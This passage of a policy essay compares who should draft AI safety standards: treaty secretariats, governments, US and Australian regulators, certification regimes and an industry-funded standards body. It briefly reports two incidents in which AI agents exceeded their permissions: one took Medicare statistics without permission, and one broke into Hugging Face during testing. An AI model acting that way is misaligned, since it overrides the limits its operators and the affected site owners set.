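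The Council's power to amend is equally uncertain. The instruction to accept or reject "the changes" suggests that the Council cannot amend them, but the draft does not rule out amendments. The Director-General must also try to reach consensus, which would probably mean rewriting the proposal during those 24 hours. The Council also has indirect influence, because it appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them by a two-thirds majority. A Director-General who hopes for a second term has a reason to avoid offending the members. This design therefore does not meet Gilardi's second condition.

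### How an amendment can break a standard

Supporters might want to rule out amendments because the draft's limits depend on each other. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the largest unmonitored cluster would need two years to reach the training limit. Suppose the Council raised the cluster limit to 160 chips, perhaps to reduce paperwork for universities, and left the training limit alone. A developer could then complete a banned run in 73 days without being monitored.

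The research restrictions matter in the same way. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If the Council deleted the restrictions and progress continued at that rate, four years later a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which the 16 unmonitored chips could perform in nine days. Neither amendment would change the headline ban, and delegates voting after a day's discussion could easily miss its effect.

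This is a good reason to have the technical body check every amendment before it takes effect. It is a weaker reason to forbid amendments, since the states could send the text back to the body, or vote on their amended version once the body had recalculated the other limits. A ban on amendments would also stop the states from removing any unrelated clause that the body had added to win a vote.

### How exclusive other AI plans are

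The 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute revises the draft treaty. A Coalition Technical Body still proposes the changes, and its head keeps the 30-day emergency power. But the Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China as members. It would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues explain that any workable agreement must include both countries and that a small council can act quickly.

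The body would still write the first draft but would lose most of its power over the result, because it could no longer build a majority around a text that one of the two governments disliked. It could still block some changes by proposing nothing, though perhaps not all. The agreement refers to "proactive" Council decisions, which suggests that the two governments could also start a change themselves. Letting either state block changes to a rule suits governments that distrust each other, but it works less well for a safety standard if the limits have to tighten as algorithms improve.

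Other plans leave the first draft with governments or agencies. Scholefield and colleagues report that under Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the parties themselves would review the training threshold at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues' own plan gives a network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when risks are unacceptable. Experts would then make decisions about particular models, but no single central body would propose standards. They also note that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed all assigned revision of the threshold to an executive body, and an agency of that kind can write and adopt a change itself.

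### Do independent secretariats perform better?

If supporters are right, international organisations should do better when their staff have more freedom from governments. The most extensive test of this is Lall's *Making International Institutions Work* (2023). He argues that states create an organisation for shared purposes and later, when circumstances or governments change, try to use it for narrow national ones. The opposing view is that the problem is staff who escape control and pursue their own goals.

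Lall compiled data on 54 institutions, including the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the vaccine alliance Gavi. He measured performance using six sets of evaluations by donor governments. To measure independence in practice, he surveyed senior officials at every institution about who proposes policies, drafts the budget and sets the governing body's agenda, and how that body makes decisions. He added the share of income from sources other than governments. A parallel index measured independence under the formal rules.

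Institutions with more independence in practice performed better on all six sets of evaluations, with an average correlation of 0.54. Lall then controlled for the number of member states, the differences in their foreign policies and the breadth of the institution's work. If an institution with average ratings gained one standard deviation of practical independence, it would move from the middle of the ranking to about the 74th percentile. The same gain in formal independence would move it only to the 52nd. The two kinds of independence were almost unrelated.

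This result supports independent technical bodies but weakens the idea that a treaty can make a body independent by giving it the right to propose. States often ignore the rules they have written, and no higher authority punishes them. In almost half of the institutions, at least one governing body worked by consensus even though its rules allowed majority votes. Consensus could also replace the draft treaty's 24-hour majority vote in practice. Lall traces real independence to alliances with charities, firms and other organisations, and to work that governments find hard to monitor.

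The study has other limits. Most of the institutions it covers distribute aid, lend money or run programmes, and it includes none of the UN bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping or telecommunications. Institutions that mainly help states negotiate agreements, the task closest to standard-setting, had less independence in practice. The survey asked whether staff propose policies, not whether anyone else may. Officials also described their own independence, though other people judged their performance.

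Independence may help an organisation succeed, but the effect may also run the other way, because governments have less reason to interfere with an organisation that works well. Lall expects influence in both directions and tried to separate the two effects statistically, but he concedes that his analysis cannot fully establish which causes which. A reviewer of the book, *Making International Institutions Work* (2024), adds that institutions with similar independence can perform very differently, and that Lall pays little attention to differences among their staff.

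### Political goals and technical means

Those differences matter because experts have their own preferences and careers. Some earlier scholars cited in Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* argue that international officials use their freedom to gain larger budgets and more influence. Others argue that bureaucracies come to treat their rules as ends in themselves. Lall replies that officials who want money and influence usually get more of both when their organisation succeeds, and that people who share its aims are more likely to apply for its jobs.

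In AI, self-selection of this kind could also make the staff unrepresentative. A body created to prevent superintelligence will probably attract people who fear it more than most voters do. Other staff may hope to work next for one of the companies they regulate. Majone's argument requires the head of the body to care more about the goal than governments do. But Gilligan and Krehbiel's case for giving up amendments requires a proposer whose aims are close to the voters', so supporters cannot rely fully on both arguments.

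Their best answer is that governments should decide the goal, such as preventing superintelligence or keeping the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack very low, and the technical body should work out which tests and limits will achieve it. Its members' personal views then matter less because they have no say over the goal. The draft treaty makes a similar division. The Secretariat, with a majority of the Council, may change definitions and methods, but any fundamental change to an article's purpose requires an amendment that every state accepts. To make the staff accountable, *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone 1998) recommends stronger checks on regulators instead of less independence.

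The division works well for technical questions, such as how many operations a second a chip performs or whether a particular camera can detect tampering. It fails where a technical choice decides how much risk people will face, or who bears the burden of avoiding it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and say they chose low limits because setting them too high would be so harmful. That may be wise, but it is a judgement about how much useful AI to give up for safety. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds from four proposals that run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. The proposals attach different rules to their thresholds, which explains some of the gap, but their shared aim of preventing catastrophe does not determine the number.

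Test design raises the same difficulty. Researchers disagree about whether regulators should have to show that a model is dangerous or developers should have to show that it is safe. When tests are unreliable, this choice determines whether most doubtful models go on sale, and no experiment can settle it. The draft treaty's Secretariat could also propose new boundaries for banned research. If a vote approved them, states would have to penalise scientists for work that had been legal the week before, even though the treaty classes the boundaries as technical definitions.

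Majone himself came to doubt the division. In a 2002 talk that the European Commission summarised, he observed that scientists' discretionary choices largely determine the later stages of a decision about risk, and that the Commission lacked the expertise to judge those choices. If something went wrong, nobody would know who was responsible. He preferred to make an agency's head answerable for the whole process, from assessing the risk to deciding what to do about it. This would make responsibility clearer but also hand the agency the value judgements the division was supposed to leave with governments. Skogstad (2008) describes a similar tension in EU rules on genetically modified organisms, where regulators faced demands both to use independent judgement and to answer to the politicians who gave them their powers.

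Governments could try to preserve the division by stating the goal as a number. That works for central banks because anyone can compare an inflation target with the change in shop prices a year or two later. If states told a technical body to keep the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe below one in a million, only the body's own experts and those of the companies it regulates could estimate whether it had succeeded.

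## The case for leaving proposals with governments

If only a technical body's own experts can tell whether it has met its goal, governments that give it the sole right to propose standards lose control of the text and struggle to judge the results. Many people would therefore leave the drafting to ministers, legislators or public agencies, because voters can replace them, directly or indirectly. A milder version would let a technical body write drafts, as long as governments could put a rival text to the vote at any time.

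In the seven-state example, letting any four states propose their own text brings the standard to 40 whatever the body wants. That stops a self-serving body, but it also stops a well-meaning one that wants a stricter standard because of spillovers.

### Voters, secrets and legal force

Australia offers a recent example of accountability. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without permission from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The company told the government only in September. According to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay, accepted every recommendation of an official inquiry and promised new standards in law. Australian voters can judge him on the outcome, whereas the Director-General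 in the draft superintelligence treaty would answer to a council of 15 states.

This kind of accountability does not extend abroad, so a host government that faithfully serves its own voters can leave people in other countries exposed to harm that a basic test would have prevented.

The need for secrecy is another reason to leave drafting with governments. A good test of hacking ability would probably draw on what intelligence agencies know about weaknesses in real systems, and few governments would share that with an international staff. Companies' secrets matter as well. Trager and colleagues, who proposed certifying whole states, warn that states might use an international monitoring body to get hold of the leading laboratories' technology. But secrecy makes it harder for voters to hold a government to account. Australia published its inquiry's 18 recommendations but withheld the full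 report, so voters can read the proposed duties but not all of the evidence behind them. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The argument from legal force is weaker. Only a state can fine a company or imprison its staff, and legislators may be more willing to enforce a rule they helped write. This explains why governments must adopt a binding standard, but not why they must draft it, since the EU already gives legal effect to standards that CEN and CENELEC write.

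### Who would write the rules at home

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in June 2026 for regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should be able to block a release that threatens public safety. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.

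The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay gives the government a smaller role in drafting than the comparison with the FAA suggests. The FAA writes the airworthiness rules that an aircraft has to meet, whereas under this proposal each developer would write its own safety framework and choose which standards and tests to rely on. An independent evaluator would review the developer's risk reports. The law would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review these criteria every year and could issue rules to keep guidance current.

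One of Anthropic's optional safeguards would further limit the agency by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could step in if a developer skipped a required report, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not stop a model that the developer and a qualified evaluator both wrongly thought safe. For the cyberattack test, the developer would choose the hacking tasks, the evaluator would comment on them, and the agency would have no test of its own to propose. Anthropic does say that governments should ideally build the capacity to evaluate models themselves.

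Amodei bases his case for keeping detailed requirements out of legislation on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary rules. He writes that a fixed list can put 95% of the compliance effort into requirements that matter very little while omitting some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its voluntary rules much more easily than a legislature can revise a statute. This is a good argument against writing tests into a statute but a weaker one for letting developers write them, because an agency can also revise its rules, and Anthropic is one of the companies the rules would bind.

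In February, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, called for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the United States regulates nuclear energy or aviation, together with compulsory checks by outside organisations (Khanna, 2026). In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, he named the federal electricity regulator as another model for the agency. By late September he was planning a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, and had given CNBC a summary. According to Stan (2026), the agency would write safety rules and license both the training and the deployment of models, and auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to it. The agency would thus propose, adopt and enforce the rules.

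Khanna's bill would ban AI that improves itself until federal safeguards exist and the agency approves the work. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would pause development of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. By late November, both bills were still at the planning or committee stage.

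Under these bills, an agency that proposed nothing would keep a ban in place, rather than a lax standard as in the seven-state example, so companies would have a strong reason to accept strict rules to resume work. Under the Sanders and Casar version, a president who liked the pause could also prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, and one who disliked it could fill them quickly and ask for the weakest rules the law allowed.

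Opponents doubt that politicians can write such rules competently. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, has said Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran lends his view some support. It would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules, within 90 days of enactment, requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill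 covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill would therefore probably not cover the breach that prompted it.

A technical body might have caught the gap, but any member of Congress can introduce a better text, and Lieu is already drafting another bill on testing and audits. If a technical body had the sole right to propose, only that body could correct its mistakes. Congress has gatekeepers too, since committees can hold up a bill and the majority's leaders largely decide what reaches the floor. But they are easier to remove than a technical body with an exclusive right would be, because voters can replace them, as they did in the midterms of November 2026.

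### Australia's plan

Australia's government is further along than Congress, having announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate compulsory safety standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes the office, which opened in July, as coordinating the work across government to "design and legislate" the AI standard. Parliament can then amend the bill. A new regulator would enforce the law, and the AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would assess models and supply expertise.

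The drafting starts with officials who work for an elected prime minister. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. The government has not yet produced a draft law, a start date or a threshold for deciding which companies the duties would cover.

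The duty to respond to updated rules may matter most, and the government has not settled who will write the updates. If the regulator does, it could hold much of the power that Khanna would give his agency. If Parliament has to pass each update, the rules may fall behind the models. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* also quotes a statement from ministers that the regulator and the institute would provide expertise "as global standards evolve", which suggests that Australia expects to take some technical content from abroad. A medium-sized country can depend on drafts written by others even if it keeps the legal right to write its own rules.

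### An agency that answers to the president

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the United States can no longer create an independent AI regulator. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026), he cites *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision. In his reading, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, and the president can dismiss whoever runs an AI regulator. President Trump had just posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

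Khanna's own model, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supports the objection. Congress created it as an independent body in 1974, but executive orders cut back that independence in 2025, before the Supreme Court's decision, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*. The White House gave its budget office oversight of the commission's rule-making, demanded shorter timelines for licences, and asked the commission to consult the defence and energy departments about radiation limits. AI Now campaigns to reverse these changes, so it is not a neutral source, but the orders show how a president can shape a regulator's proposals without dismissing anyone.

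In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) supports creating an AI commission, preferably with five members, but concedes that Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to make it independent. He suggests that the president could publicly promise not to remove members without good cause, but admits that nobody could enforce the promise. This is the commitment problem that Majone described. The promise would be least reliable when a company close to the president had just failed a test.

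Anthropic's framework relies more on the courts. In one version, the agency would have to sue to get a remedy. It could act first in an emergency, but its order would lapse if a court did not uphold it. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions through a fast-track review. Anthropic also wants Congress to leave state laws in force unless it passes a rigorous federal regime, so that states could keep proposing rules the White House disliked. The court safeguards protect companies from a president who uses the agency to punish them, but they do much less about a president who tells the agency to propose nothing. The independence of the states is a more useful check on that.

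Presidents can also intervene without an AI regulator. On 12 June 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A statute with published tests and a right of appeal might constrain such orders better than current arrangements do. Defenders of government drafting can also argue that presidential control is a form of accountability, because voters who dislike how a president runs the agency can elect someone else. Those voters may have to wait four years, though, and AI policy will be one issue among many.

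Gadinis prefers to have a private board write the standards, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body. Gadinis's model is international accounting, where regulators can veto appointments to the standard-setting board but do not write its text. By his own account, though, the accounting profession gave up control of the board after the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards, but the United States never adopted them and has a separate board. Powerful states can evidently insist on steering the rules that bind them, although the regulators in this case got most of what they wanted by withholding recognition rather than drafting rules.

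### Certifying states

The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 tries to give governments common standards while leaving regulation in their hands. It would cover civilian AI only, and would work in roughly this order:

1. States agree on the organisation's structure, ideally within six months of a global summit. They negotiate the standards themselves separately.
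2. Once enough states agree on minimum standards, each writes them into its own law. Its own regulator deals with its companies, so the international staff do not need access to the laboratories. A state without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor firms for it.
3. The organisation checks whether the state's regulation meets the standards and, if so, certifies the state.
4. Certified states ban AI-related imports from uncertified states and may also withhold chips.
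5. After a transition period, a state has to have such bans in its law to keep its own certificate.

The last step is meant to solve an old problem with sanctions. Governments usually have to agree to punish a rule-breaker, and each would rather others bore the cost. Here every certified state imposes the bans by default, because otherwise it would lose its own market access. Trager and colleagues point out that states would need to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

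The threat of losing market access could persuade a state to accept a standard it would otherwise refuse. In the earlier invented figures, the basic test leaves the host of the AI firms worse off by 6 and the stricter test leaves it worse off by 20. If exclusion from foreign markets would leave the host worse off by 15, it accepts the basic test and refuses the stricter one. If the loss from exclusion would be 25, it accepts either. But the stricter test leaves the states as a group worse off by 6, so a strong enough threat can impose a bad standard as effectively as a good one. Who writes the standard therefore matters more when enforcement is more effective.

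Trager and colleagues leave open who may propose standards, listing the process for creating them among the matters that states still have to settle. They want a board with seats for the states that host frontier AI, for other states, and for technical experts and civil society, with procedures that respect the interests of both groups of states. Seats would give the leading states some control over the rules, and so a reason to join. But if only the staff could propose standards, the organisation would resemble the draft superintelligence treaty with trade sanctions added. If any board member could propose them, a frontier state could ask for a laxer rule whenever its companies fell behind.

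Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies uses a similar incentive. Members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, and other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which protects its right to write its own laws, but Amodei does not explain who would write the standards for joining.

### Rival forums and deadlock

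Governments that want to keep the right to propose standards also compete over where to propose them. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The announcement left open who could propose a standard. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an international forum led by the United States. Whichever country convenes such a body usually has considerable influence over its first agenda, which gives the other a reason to stay away.

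The United Nations has a stronger claim to neutrality than either country, but its new AI bodies have little power. In August 2025, the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's mandate is to write reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue was scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and again in New York in 2027. Neither body can put a binding standard to a vote. The United States still objected when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, which suggests it would also oppose a UN body with that power.

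The main international objection to leaving proposals with governments is that rivalry between them can end in deadlock. The US lawmaker Ro Khanna wants a treaty between the United States and China that would pause work on self-improving AI and on AI that exceeds human abilities, and require shutdown switches, audits and verification. IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that he told a congressional hearing in December 2026 that with Trump in the White House a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow". He then turned to narrower issues on which he thought the two countries could act quickly, starting with cyberattacks on the internet.

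A sole proposer would not necessarily do better than governments. Suppose that only two of the seven states matter, the ones that want strictness 10 and 70, and that both must agree. If the status quo is 24, no change can pass, whoever writes the text, because any increase is worse for state 10 and any cut is worse for state 70. If the status quo is 0, both would accept anything up to 20. There is still very little binding international regulation of frontier AI, so the real situation looks more like the second case. Rival powers that disagree about almost everything could still gain from a modest common minimum. A neutral body might help them find it, but they would not need to give that body the exclusive right to propose. The example leaves out verification, without which the two sides might not trust each other to keep even a modest bargain.

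Governments can also start without their rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could begin and expand later, since others might join to avoid being left out. Australia's law would not need any other country's consent, but it would bind only companies that want to operate there. A company with no Australian business could still release an agent that reached Australian websites.

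Deadlock within a country may be harder to break. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord that relied mainly on voluntary steps such as safety audits. An executive order has ruled out compulsory licensing of new models before release. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. These require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, but the companies write the frameworks themselves.

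## The case for an industry-funded standards body, and the case against any central body

Laws in California, New York and Illinois leave each AI company to write its own safety framework. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants the companies to pay for a shared body that would test all their models in the same way. He published his plan on 14 July 2026, and by September three leading companies were preparing a version without government oversight. Some critics expect that a body dependent on AI companies for money would go easy on them. Others oppose any central body, whoever pays for it.

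### What Hassabis proposed

His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms and gets its money from them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA and has legal power over its rules. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asks the United States to set up a similar body for frontier AI. It would work roughly like this:

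1. The body picks a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and sets the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". It updates them regularly.
2. The body encourages any organisation with such a model to publish technical details, keep its systems secure, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.
3. These organisations voluntarily share each new frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
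4. Once the tests prove "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can release it in the United States. The rule could cover foreign models and open ones, which anybody can download.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

The companies would help write the first tests, and the body would revise them perhaps every three months. Hassabis wants the body to write its own tests eventually and keep them secret from the companies, because a model trained on a test can do well on it without being safer elsewhere.

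In his text, Hassabis says only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority. It would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, alongside people from industry, government and open-source AI.

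The plan is vague about how much companies would have to do. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model the day before release would comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis sets no minimum. He also doesn't say who would decide that the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If the body decided, the companies funding it could influence when their own obligations began. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepts the practical case for a voluntary start but wants a precise plan for making the rules compulsory and independent audits of whether companies meet them.

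### Why supporters want industry money

Hassabis argues that only substantial funding, probably most of it from industry, can attract the best technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing needs. The United States has a public body that tests models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, but it is small. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a procedural rule in the House of Representatives has capped funding in a bill to strengthen CAISI at $20 million, and CAISI might lack the authority to do its job even with more money.

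CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Kahn reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, and that the Trump administration had replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A private body could hire people with that background more easily, although its critics would probably object to those hires.

Supporters also expect an industry body to move faster, since it can start without an act of Congress. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running by the end of 2026. He called the government's June order against Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call". Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners, hoping to avoid a similar order. Companies with this experience have a reason to share their models early if they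 get predictable treatment in return.

An industry-funded body also had political advantages. The administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing system, and Kahn thought it more likely to accept a body that was voluntary at first, somewhat independent of government and free of cost to taxpayers. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred such a body to direct federal regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei's rival plan would give a federal agency power to block releases from the first day.

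Hassabis hopes the American body would lead to shared international standards. If foreign companies had to pass its tests to reach American users, its standards could spread without a treaty. Kahn compares this with medicines, where many countries rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. But a state that builds a model for its own military doesn't need American customers, so the body would have no way to make it follow the standards.

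### From the proposal to the Standards Authority

Kahn cites a July Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an AI standards body under the SEC. That plan stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information, says that officials had drafted an executive order, but that it lost momentum after Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang objected in public. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within the industry before the government got involved.

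On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

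According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the Authority would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, define what the companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice, set the qualifications for independent auditors, and support outside organisations that test models before release.

The companies had considered two people for chief executive: Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science and technology office. The shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The planners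 had not yet approached everyone on the list.

They had also not settled how the Authority would divide the work with CAISI. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted the Authority to run its own tests, while others were less sure that it should test at all. In June, OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation had instead proposed a stronger CAISI as the government's leading institution in this field, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

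Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers. By early December there was no reliable report of a launch, so Hassabis looked unlikely to have a body at work before the end of the year, as he had hoped to. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he stopped running Google's AI work in August but still chairs DeepMind and says he will spend more time on policy.

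Losing federal oversight changes who has power over the standards. FINRA answers to the SEC, but the Authority would write standards with no overseer to accept or reject them. The main constraint on it would be that companies could leave. Suppose three companies want strictness 30, 50 and 60 on the scale from the seven-state example, and current practice stands at 24. The first company will accept nothing above 36. If the standard works only when all three take part, the body can't set it above 36, however independent its experts are.

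A law that kept untested models off the American market would make leaving much more expensive, and the reluctant company might then accept 50. Bengio's question about when the rules become compulsory therefore matters a great deal. Brookings, a Washington think tank, took a similar view of an earlier proposal for an American-led standards body, which AI executives made at the G7 summit in June. Its *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* urged governments to accept the proposal and make it binding.

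### Can the body be independent of the companies that fund it?

Nine days after Hassabis's plan came out, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, in which Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examine the design choices. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They think a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable, but that its design will determine whether the public trusts it.

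Critics compare an industry-funded standards body with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold bonds paid the agencies to grade them, and many mortgage bonds with the highest grades later collapsed. An agency that graded harshly risked losing the customer to a competitor. A single AI standards body would face less of this pressure because it would have no competitors, but it would depend on very few funders. If three companies paid equal shares, one departure would cost the body a third of its income.

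The evidence from FINRA is more direct, though most of it comes from critics. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, thinks its fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

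These findings suggest that an industry-funded regulator can be lenient, but they don't show that industry funding is the cause, because they don't compare FINRA with a publicly funded regulator doing the same job. They also concern enforcement, whereas the Standards Authority would begin by writing standards. Leniency is harder to see there because there may be no stricter text to compare with the adopted one.

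FINRA requires the public governors on its board to outnumber those from industry. The CFR paper warns of "composition drift", in which conflicts of interest among the public members gradually shift the board's priorities. Even with six independent members and five from industry, the industry can win with just one independent vote. Independence is also hard to define in a small field. Christiano, for example, advises a government testing centre and sits on the board of a foundation tied to one of the companies.

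Companies currently decide, release by release, whether outsiders may test a model under a non-disclosure agreement. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal would leave them much of that discretion. A tester who publishes an awkward result may be denied access to the next model, and even a well-funded, independent board can't evaluate a model it never receives. Guaranteed access would create a different problem, because a body holding unreleased models from every leading laboratory would be a prime target for spies.

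The CFR proposal would split the body's work into three parts: writing specifications, building shared testing tools and evaluating models. AI companies could pay for the tools, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons, but none of their money could go to the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean.

This seems affordable, because writing a specification needs far less computing power than testing every new model against it. But the plans for the Standards Authority come close to the reverse. Outside organisations would do at least some of the testing, and the companies would pay for the body that writes the standards. An honest tester can still pass a dangerous model if the specification leaves out the danger.

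### Who counts as "frontier"

In Hassabis's plan, the body that writes the tests also decides which models have to take them. Suppose six companies' best models score 92, 90, 88, 79, 76 and 60 on its benchmarks. A threshold of 85 covers three companies, and a threshold of 75 covers five. The body could therefore add or remove two companies by moving the threshold, without changing any safety requirement.

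Either threshold could serve the leading companies. A threshold of 75 would make two smaller rivals pay for tests and audits, while a threshold of 85 would spare them that cost but deny them the frontier laboratory label. Hassabis told Axios that being a frontier laboratory would be a "prestige kind of asset". If business customers came to expect the label, the top three would benefit from keeping the group small.

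People already disagreed about these choices in September. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and the planners didn't expect the first round to include Meta or many open-source developers, according to 李. Some people in the industry feared that the Authority would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers in particular would struggle to help write the standards.

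The choice of benchmarks matters as well as the score. A specialised biology model might score badly on general reasoning tests and still help someone to make a pathogen. And if the body raises the threshold as the best models improve, an older or cheaper model can fall out of the frontier class without becoming less dangerous. Hassabis expects that within 18 months open-source models could have today's hacking abilities and much more serious biological and nuclear ones. A threshold tied to a fixed level of danger would cover those models, but as the technology spread it would also cover more and more developers, including the start-ups and academics he wants to exempt.

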